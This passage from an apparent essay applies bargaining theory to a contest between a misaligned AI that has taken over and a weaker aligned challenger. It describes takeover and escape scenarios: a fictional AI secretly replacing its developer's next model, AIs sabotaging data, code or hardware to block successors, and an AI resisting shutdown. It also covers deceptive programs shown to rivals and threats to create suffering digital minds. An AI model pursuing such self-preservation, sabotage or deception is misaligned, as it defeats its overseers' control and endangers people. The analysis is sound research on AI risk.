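If AIs acquire these abilities in the same order, they will first recognize the danger, then become able to improve themselves, and only later be able to do so safely. Salib therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. Present-day models already help build their successors, but they do so at their developers' request, so this is not a good test of the prediction.

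An AI that modifies itself also faces a theoretical obstacle to keeping its goal. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* discusses how to build an agent that is willing to modify itself and will very probably keep the same goal. An agent cannot formally prove that everything it believes is true, so it has trouble justifying full trust in a successor that reasons the same way. This rules out certainty from formal proof, but an AI might be satisfied with good evidence.

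### How much would a pause help?

An incumbent that stopped improving for a while could lose most of its head start. Suppose it is two years ahead of the challenger and capability doubles every four months, so it is 64 times as capable. If it stopped improving for 18 months while the challenger continued, its head start would shrink to six months, and it would be about 2.8 times as capable.

The pause would come too late to prevent a takeover if the AI could seize power without improving itself. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine such a case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's summary, their fictional AI, Sable, finds that further training would change its goals and that it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand. It replaces its developer's next model with one of its own design and goes on gathering power. A takeover of this kind would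 be unusually favorable for a challenger, because the incumbent could control the world while still being far from the limits of intelligence.

Several replies suggest that the pause would be short or incomplete:

- **Safer improvements.** The incumbent could run on faster chips or make more copies of itself. Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but thinks it is a limited one and that people might notice a new chip factory. After a takeover, it would not matter if they noticed. If industry doubled every year, the incumbent's factories would almost triple during an 18-month pause.
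- **Small steps.** *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation of AI has to align only a slightly more capable successor. The essay is about trustworthy AIs, but a misaligned one could use the same method. The risk would still add up. If each step had a 98 percent chance of preserving its aims, 20 steps would have a 67 percent chance.
- **Failure to notice.** A commenter on *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* observes that people could tell a narrowly focused AI to improve a program that happened to be its own code. It need not recognize any danger to its goals.
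- **Reckless competitors.** One of KvmanThinking's commenters imagines 100 AIs, 99 of which refuse to build a successor that might not share their aims. The hundredth doesn't care, so it builds the successor.
- **The value of power.** *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* suggests that a more powerful successor with only some of the AI's goals may be worth the risk.

The last two replies matter most because a challenger could cause the incumbent to resume improving itself. Suppose an unimproved incumbent has a 50 percent chance of defeating a growing challenger, while an improved version would certainly win but has a 30 percent chance of losing the incumbent's aims. Improving gives those aims a 70 percent chance of prevailing, so the incumbent should improve itself. If it knew of no challenger and had a 95 percent chance of staying in power without improving, it should wait.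 A challenger would therefore benefit from a pause mainly while it stayed hidden.

Salib also suggests that AIs that fear more capable systems might try to stop humans from building them, for example by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. The incumbent would have the same reason to sabotage a challenger, and a pause might make it search harder.

The challenger would face the same alignment problem as soon as it tried to improve itself. If neither side could solve it, both might stop at about the same level of capability, and the incumbent would still have more machines. If the problem were solvable, an incumbent with most of the world's chips could put far more copies of itself to work on it. A pause in the incumbent's self-improvement is probably the internal weakness most useful to a challenger, but the challenger would be more likely to catch up than to overtake.

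### Would a split help an aligned challenger?

A part of the incumbent that broke away would probably be misaligned too, because people would reject many more possible aims than they would endorse, and random drift doesn't favor the ones they would endorse. A part that had kept more of what its developers tried to teach it would be an exception, but the challenger would have trouble telling such a part from one that was only pretending to be one.

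A civil war within the incumbent could still weaken both factions. Suppose the incumbent has 1,000 machines and the challenger has 10 of equal quality. If the incumbent split into groups of 600 and 400 that fought to the end, the larger group would have about 447 machines left under Lanchester's square law. The challenger would then be outnumbered 45 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. If the groups had 510 and 490 machines, about 141 would survive, and the ratio would be 14 to 1. If the winning group and the challenger then grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay the same, but the challenger would still lose an open battle.

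The challenger could gain more by acting during the war, when both groups would be short of machines to search for it or guard unused land. It might also be able to trade its support for territory. But people living near either group's factories could die in the fighting, and the winner would have learned to watch for the next split.

The best chance of a useful split would probably come soon after the takeover, before the incumbent had tested its copies or set up supervision. After that, it could use each secure period to secure the next, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". A challenger that waited decades for the incumbent to split might therefore find it more united than before.

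## Would the two sides settle instead of fighting?

If fighting would probably fail and waiting might make things worse, the challenger could try to negotiate. War destroys things that both sides want, so even enemies with opposite aims have a reason to agree on a division without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they so often fight anyway.

### The bargaining range

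Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both.

The same reasoning works for unequal opponents. Let p be the challenger's chance of winning, c the cost of war to the challenger and k the cost to the incumbent, all as fractions of everything at stake. War is worth p − c to the challenger and 1 − p − k to the incumbent. Both prefer peace if the challenger's share x satisfies

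p − c < x < p + k.

Suppose the challenger would win a war with a probability of 10 percent, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 1 percent of the total. War is then worth 9 percent of the total to the challenger and 89 percent to the incumbent, so both would prefer a settlement that gives the challenger between 9 and 11 percent. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

The width of the range of deals both sides would accept depends only on how much a war would destroy or use up. Its position depends on each side's chance of winning, so a challenger can't make up for military weakness by negotiating, because anything that improves the incumbent's odds in battle also gets it better terms.

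The calculation treats a secure 9 percent as equal to a 9 percent chance of everything. If the people who depended on the challenger would accept even a secure 3 percent rather than gamble, a settlement would be easier to reach, but an incumbent that knew this would offer them less.

### Hidden strength

If both players in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight and no split could satisfy both. Smaller disagreements can also prevent a settlement. If the challenger thought it had a 15 percent chance of winning and the incumbent thought the challenger's chance was 5 percent, the challenger would demand at least 14 percent of what was at stake and the incumbent would offer at most 6 percent. Such disagreements are likely, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and there would be no earlier war of this kind to learn from.

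Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because a weak challenger has an incentive to claim it is strong. It could prove its strength by revealing the software flaw it planned to exploit, but the incumbent would then repair the flaw. Fearon notes that states have the same problem with war plans, which can lose their value once the enemy knows them.

A hidden challenger would give away even more by opening talks. If its chance of winning fell from 10 to 3 percent once the incumbent knew it existed, it could expect at most 4 percent of what is at stake from negotiation, compared with 9 percent from a surprise attack.

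Uncertainty also gives the stronger side a reason to make low offers. Suppose the incumbent thinks the challenger is equally likely to be strong, with a 10 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 2 percent chance. Either would accept an offer of about 9 percent, which would leave the incumbent with 91 percent. Only a weak challenger would accept about 1 percent. If the incumbent offered that, it would keep 99 percent against a weak challenger and expect 89 percent from a war against a strong one, for an average of 94 percent. It would therefore make the low offer, despite the even chance of war.

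But better information does not always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points to the 1930s, when Britain and France made growing concessions to Hitler while they were unsure how much he wanted. Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of his aims. A challenger that learned exactly what the incumbent wanted might likewise conclude that no acceptable deal existed.

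An incumbent might also refuse a deal to protect its reputation. Fearon argues that a state may fight a costly war so that others do not think it weak for conceding. A singleton with no other rivals would have little reason to do this, but a dominant system that expected more challengers might well do so.

### Promises that neither side can enforce

Suppose both sides agree that the challenger has a 10 percent chance of winning now, but that this will soon fall to 1 percent because the incumbent's factories are multiplying. Suppose also that fighting would lose each side 1 percent of what is at stake. Once the challenger's chance has fallen, the bargaining range, meaning the settlements both sides prefer to fighting, will give the challenger between 0 and 2 percent. Whatever the incumbent promises today, it will later honor at most 2 percent, because it would do better by fighting than by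 giving up more. The challenger can expect 9 percent from fighting now, so it prefers to fight.

Giving the challenger output in advance might not be enough to change this. Suppose the agreement covers 100 years of equal output and the balance of power shifts after one year. Even if the incumbent gave the challenger all of the first year's output and 2 percent of the rest, the challenger would receive only 2.98 percent of the total.

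In this example, the challenger fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 2 percentage points, which is the combined damage the war would do to both sides. If its chance were going to fall only to 9 percent, the incumbent could still credibly promise it almost 10 percent, and the challenger would have no reason to attack. Powell shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts faster than the benefit of avoiding that damage can offset, so wars that would do little damage to either side are the hardest to prevent.

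A rising challenger has the opposite problem. Suppose its chance of winning is 10 percent today but will reach 40 percent as its technology catches up. It will then accept no less than 39 percent, which would leave the incumbent with at most 61. The incumbent expects 89 percent from a war today, so it attacks. The challenger would promise never to use its future strength, but once it was stronger it would have good reason to ask for more. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than a future attack. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

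A challenger could be catching up with the incumbent in software while falling behind in industry. Unless these trends roughly cancelled out, one side would have a reason to attack early.

Fearon suggests that the side gaining strength could give the other some of what makes it stronger, as European powers did when they compensated one another with territory. An incumbent could hand over factories, and a rising challenger could limit its chips and allow inspections. But Powell shows that such concessions can also cause wars. If handing over a mountain pass would shift the military balance all at once, the side that holds it may fight rather than give it up. Handing over a complete chip supply chain could have the same effect, because it might turn a dependent enclave into a lasting rival.

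The advantage of striking first creates a similar problem. In the table, each side's loss from fighting stays at 1 percent, but the challenger's chance of winning depends on who attacks first.

| Who has the advantage | Challenger's chance if it attacks | Challenger's chance if the incumbent attacks | Least the challenger accepts | Most the incumbent concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
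| Attacker | 12% | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| Defender | 8% | 12% | 7% | 13% |

When the attacker has the advantage, no agreed division is stable. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot risk turning their backs. Repeated dealings do not build trust, because the loser has no later chance to respond. He doubts that this has caused many wars by itself, since the European leaders of 1914 strongly believed in the advantage of striking first and had still kept the peace for years with the same weapons. But a software exploit that works only once could make surprise much more valuable than it was in 1914.

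Even if a peace would hold, a side may choose war because guarding the peace would take too many resources. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment. An incumbent that conceded 9 percent and used another 3 percent to watch the challenger would keep 88 percent, slightly less than it would expect from war.

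### Can the two sides share what they cannot divide?

Some prizes cannot be split, such as the highest authority in a singleton. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes often explain wars, because rivals can compensate each other with something else or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts.

Powell argues that indivisible prizes are really another commitment problem. The two sides could hold a lottery that gave the challenger a 10 percent chance of getting everything. On average, the challenger would get 10 percent of the prize's value and the incumbent 90 percent, each 1 point more than from war. But an incumbent that lost the draw would still have all its weapons and no reason to hand over the prize. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build AI and also treats the inability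 to commit as the most important danger.

### Reading each other's code

An AI could perhaps let a rival inspect the program that will make its future decisions, whereas states cannot show one another what they will decide. In a series that opens with *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider how far such abilities would prevent wars between advanced AIs.

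The simplest case is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other's program as text. One such program keeps the peace if the other program is identical to itself, and attacks otherwise. If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else is attacked and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. The players reach peace in a single round, without a court or a history of trust.

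Tennenholtz proved a much more general result, that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Programs could therefore enforce unfair deals, including one that gave the challenger almost nothing, if the incumbent could hold it to that little.

The exact-match rule is also fragile, because two peaceful programs that differ by one comma would attack each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a less fragile alternative. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run their opponents' programs instead of comparing the text, and so respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike.

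All these results assume that the program a player reveals controls what it does. An incumbent could show the challenger a peaceful program while a different one commanded its drones. It could prove that the peaceful program existed but would have great difficulty proving that no other program existed. If the two AIs were neural networks, neither could easily read the other's plans from its code.

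Inspection is more dangerous for the weaker side. A challenger that revealed its own network would give the incumbent a copy to practice on, like the one KataGo's attackers had. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that each side could instead copy itself and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what the two sides needed to reach a bargain, so they might reveal that the challenger had a 10 percent chance of winning, but not how it planned to attack. This would solve the problem of secret exploits if both sides could trust the computer running the copies. If the incumbent had built that computer, it could have secretly set it up to record everything.

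### A jointly built enforcer

The two sides could also build a third AI to enforce their agreement. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese superintelligences design an AI called Consensus-1, whose main task is to enforce a treaty between them. This task takes priority over any later orders or attempts to retrain the AI.

The parties in that scenario are AIs from two nuclear-armed powers. Each has a government and an industry behind it, so each can offer and threaten a lot. A late challenger could offer and threaten much less. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, is somewhat closer to the situation here because it has several rival companies and a misaligned AI that resists being shut down, but those companies are only a month apart.

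An enforcer would have to be able to punish the stronger side. If it controlled fewer machines than the incumbent, the incumbent could ignore it, so the incumbent would have to give up most of its forces or at least the chip factories that supplied them. In the worked example, the two sides together save only 2 percent of the total by avoiding war. An incumbent would probably not hand over most of its power for a share of that saving, unless war would be much more destructive.

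Both sides would also need to understand the enforcer well enough to trust it. The more capable side could hide a flaw in it that the other was unlikely to find, or leave some machines off the list it handed over. They could reduce the risk of unlisted machines by exchanging machines in small batches, with each side sending its next batch only after proof that the other had delivered the previous one.

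People would take a further risk by agreeing to an enforcer that nobody could overrule. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Consensus-1 would end human control, even if humans had designed the treaty. An aligned challenger might still prefer the treaty to losing a war, but its human allies could not correct a mistake in it later.

### Merging the two sides' goals

A more ambitious agreement would replace both AIs with a single successor that pursued a mixture of their goals. The two sides would then no longer exist separately, so neither would have to watch the other.

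The mixture would need careful design. Suppose each side simply wants as many resources as possible, and the successor gives the challenger's goal a weight of 10 percent and the incumbent's a weight of 90 percent. If it adds up the weighted resources, it will give everything to the incumbent, because each unit counts nine times as much there. If it instead chooses the challenger's share x to maximize

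0.1 · ln(x) + 0.9 · ln(1 − x),

the best choice is x = 10 percent, because the logarithm makes each further unit worth less to a side that already has many. A negotiator who overlooked this difference could agree to a weight of 10 percent and receive nothing.

A more basic objection in *AI 2027 Response*, which Salib also made about self-improvement, is that nobody knows how to extract a model's values and put them into another system. Even if a method existed, it might take too long. The essay suggests that two AIs might therefore prefer a lottery that eliminated one of them, or simply fight. A lottery would not require extracting values, but the loser would still have to accept its own destruction.

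Either side could also cheat before the merger by changing its goals or misreporting them. If the successor promised to meet both sides' basic needs first, the incumbent could claim that it needed most of the galaxy. The challenger would also have trouble stating its own goal, because people disagree about what they want and expect to change their minds. A successor that locked in one version of human aims, at a tenth of the total weight, would leave people little room to revise those aims later.

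### Why capable AIs might still fight

Clifton gives three reasons why even very capable AIs might not use such methods:

- **Time pressure.** Building a more transparent successor may be slow, and an AI that paused to do so could fall behind its rival.
- **The order of inventions.** AIs may become able to start destructive wars before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors.
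- **Complexity.** An AI civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only through enormous simulations.

The two sides are most likely to be short of time and to lack the necessary abilities early on, when an incumbent would be least secure and a challenger would have the most to bargain with. The best time to negotiate could therefore come before either side knew how to make an agreement binding.

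Even with better methods of commitment, the two sides could still end up at war. Suppose the challenger irrevocably commits to refusing anything below 10.5 percent at the same time as the incumbent commits to conceding no more than 9.5 percent. They would fight even though both figures lie within the bargaining range. Clifton suggests that AIs could add a condition to each commitment, such as bargaining again if the first commitments clash. This helps only if both sides add compatible conditions before they learn of the clash.

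Some AIs might also mind war less than the model assumes. Training that rewards an AI for doing better than others, rather than for doing well, could make it spiteful. If the incumbent valued the challenger's losses enough to offset its own, its highest offer in the example would fall from 11 to 10 percent. Clifton considers it unlikely that an AI would see no downside to war, but milder spite would still narrow the range of deals both sides would accept.

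An aligned challenger could make such mistakes too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that an AI can sincerely try to do what its overseers want and still start a conflict they would not endorse. It might be bad at cooperating, or it might misjudge how much its overseers would give up for peace. Asking them would help if there were time and the challenger could explain the choice to them.

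### How threats distort a bargain

A threat is a commitment to do something harmful unless the other side gives way. An incumbent could threaten to kill people under its control, or to create digital minds and make them suffer, if the challenger refused its terms. Suppose the challenger considered this harm as bad as losing another 5 percent of the total. Its losses from war would rise from 1 to 6 percent, and the least it would accept would fall from 9 to 4 percent. The bargaining range would widen, which should make peace easier, but all the added deals would favor the incumbent.

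The threat works because the challenger cares about people, and the same concern would limit what it could threaten in return.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, a series written partly with Fin Moorhouse) treats threats as a separate problem for futures that depend on trade and compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force, so they consider compromise all the more important. But a side that compromises with a rival that uses threats may get much less value than its share of resources suggests, because the rival can spend part of its own share on whatever that side finds worst.

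The obvious defense against threats is to refuse to give in. If the challenger could prove that no threat would change its terms, an incumbent would gain nothing by making one. But an incumbent that did not believe the proof, or had already committed to carrying out its threat, might do so anyway. Clifton warns that better methods of commitment could increase the total harm from threats, because they make threats as well as promises more credible.

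Surrogate goals are a proposal for limiting this harm. The challenger's designers would give it an extra aim that mattered to nobody, such as preventing simulations of clouds, and make it respond to threats against that aim exactly as it would to threats against people. The incumbent could then get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. However, the incumbent would have to believe that the challenger would respond this way, and a spiteful incumbent might threaten people anyway.

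### What could people get from a partial settlement?

The most useful terms would be those that came to hurt whichever side broke them. If the incumbent agreed to deliver money or supplies each year, it could stop whenever it chose. Self-sufficient territory would keep the challenger's chance of winning from collapsing, which would give the incumbent a continuing reason to honor the agreement. Weapons suited to defense would also be safer for both sides than weapons suited to a surprise attack, as the table above shows.

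People outside that territory would need separate terms, such as a right to move there, food and medicine until they could leave, and a ban on creating minds in order to harm them. To check compliance, the challenger could count the people who arrived, but it could not easily search the incumbent's data centers for suffering minds.

A settlement could be generous to people while taking very little from the incumbent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an incumbent that had spread through the solar system could leave people the whole planet, with its sunlight unblocked, and give up almost nothing. People might value the Earth far more than an equal amount of energy elsewhere, which would make a trade worthwhile. Soon after a takeover, however, the Earth would be nearly all the incumbent had. The challenger might have to accept a small region at first, with a promise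 of more once the incumbent had moved its industry into space. By then the incumbent would be much stronger, so that promise would be one of the least reliable in the agreement.

### Why an unopposed incumbent may offer nothing

All these bargains depend on the challenger being able to do some damage. If it had no chance of winning and the incumbent could suppress it without any loss to itself, the upper end of the bargaining range would be zero, and the incumbent would have no selfish reason to offer anything.

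*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI and human authority. Without strong alignment or institutions to restrain it, a sufficiently capable AI that plans far enough ahead will choose confrontation by default. The paper does not cover contests among several AIs or human groups, so its result applies better to a singleton than to an incumbent that still has a serious rival.

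Even a singleton might have a reason to take the Earth from people, although it would give up very little by leaving it to them. People who kept a planet might someday build another challenger. If the incumbent saw even a one-in-a-billion chance that such a challenger would take everything, its expected loss would be greater than the value of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.
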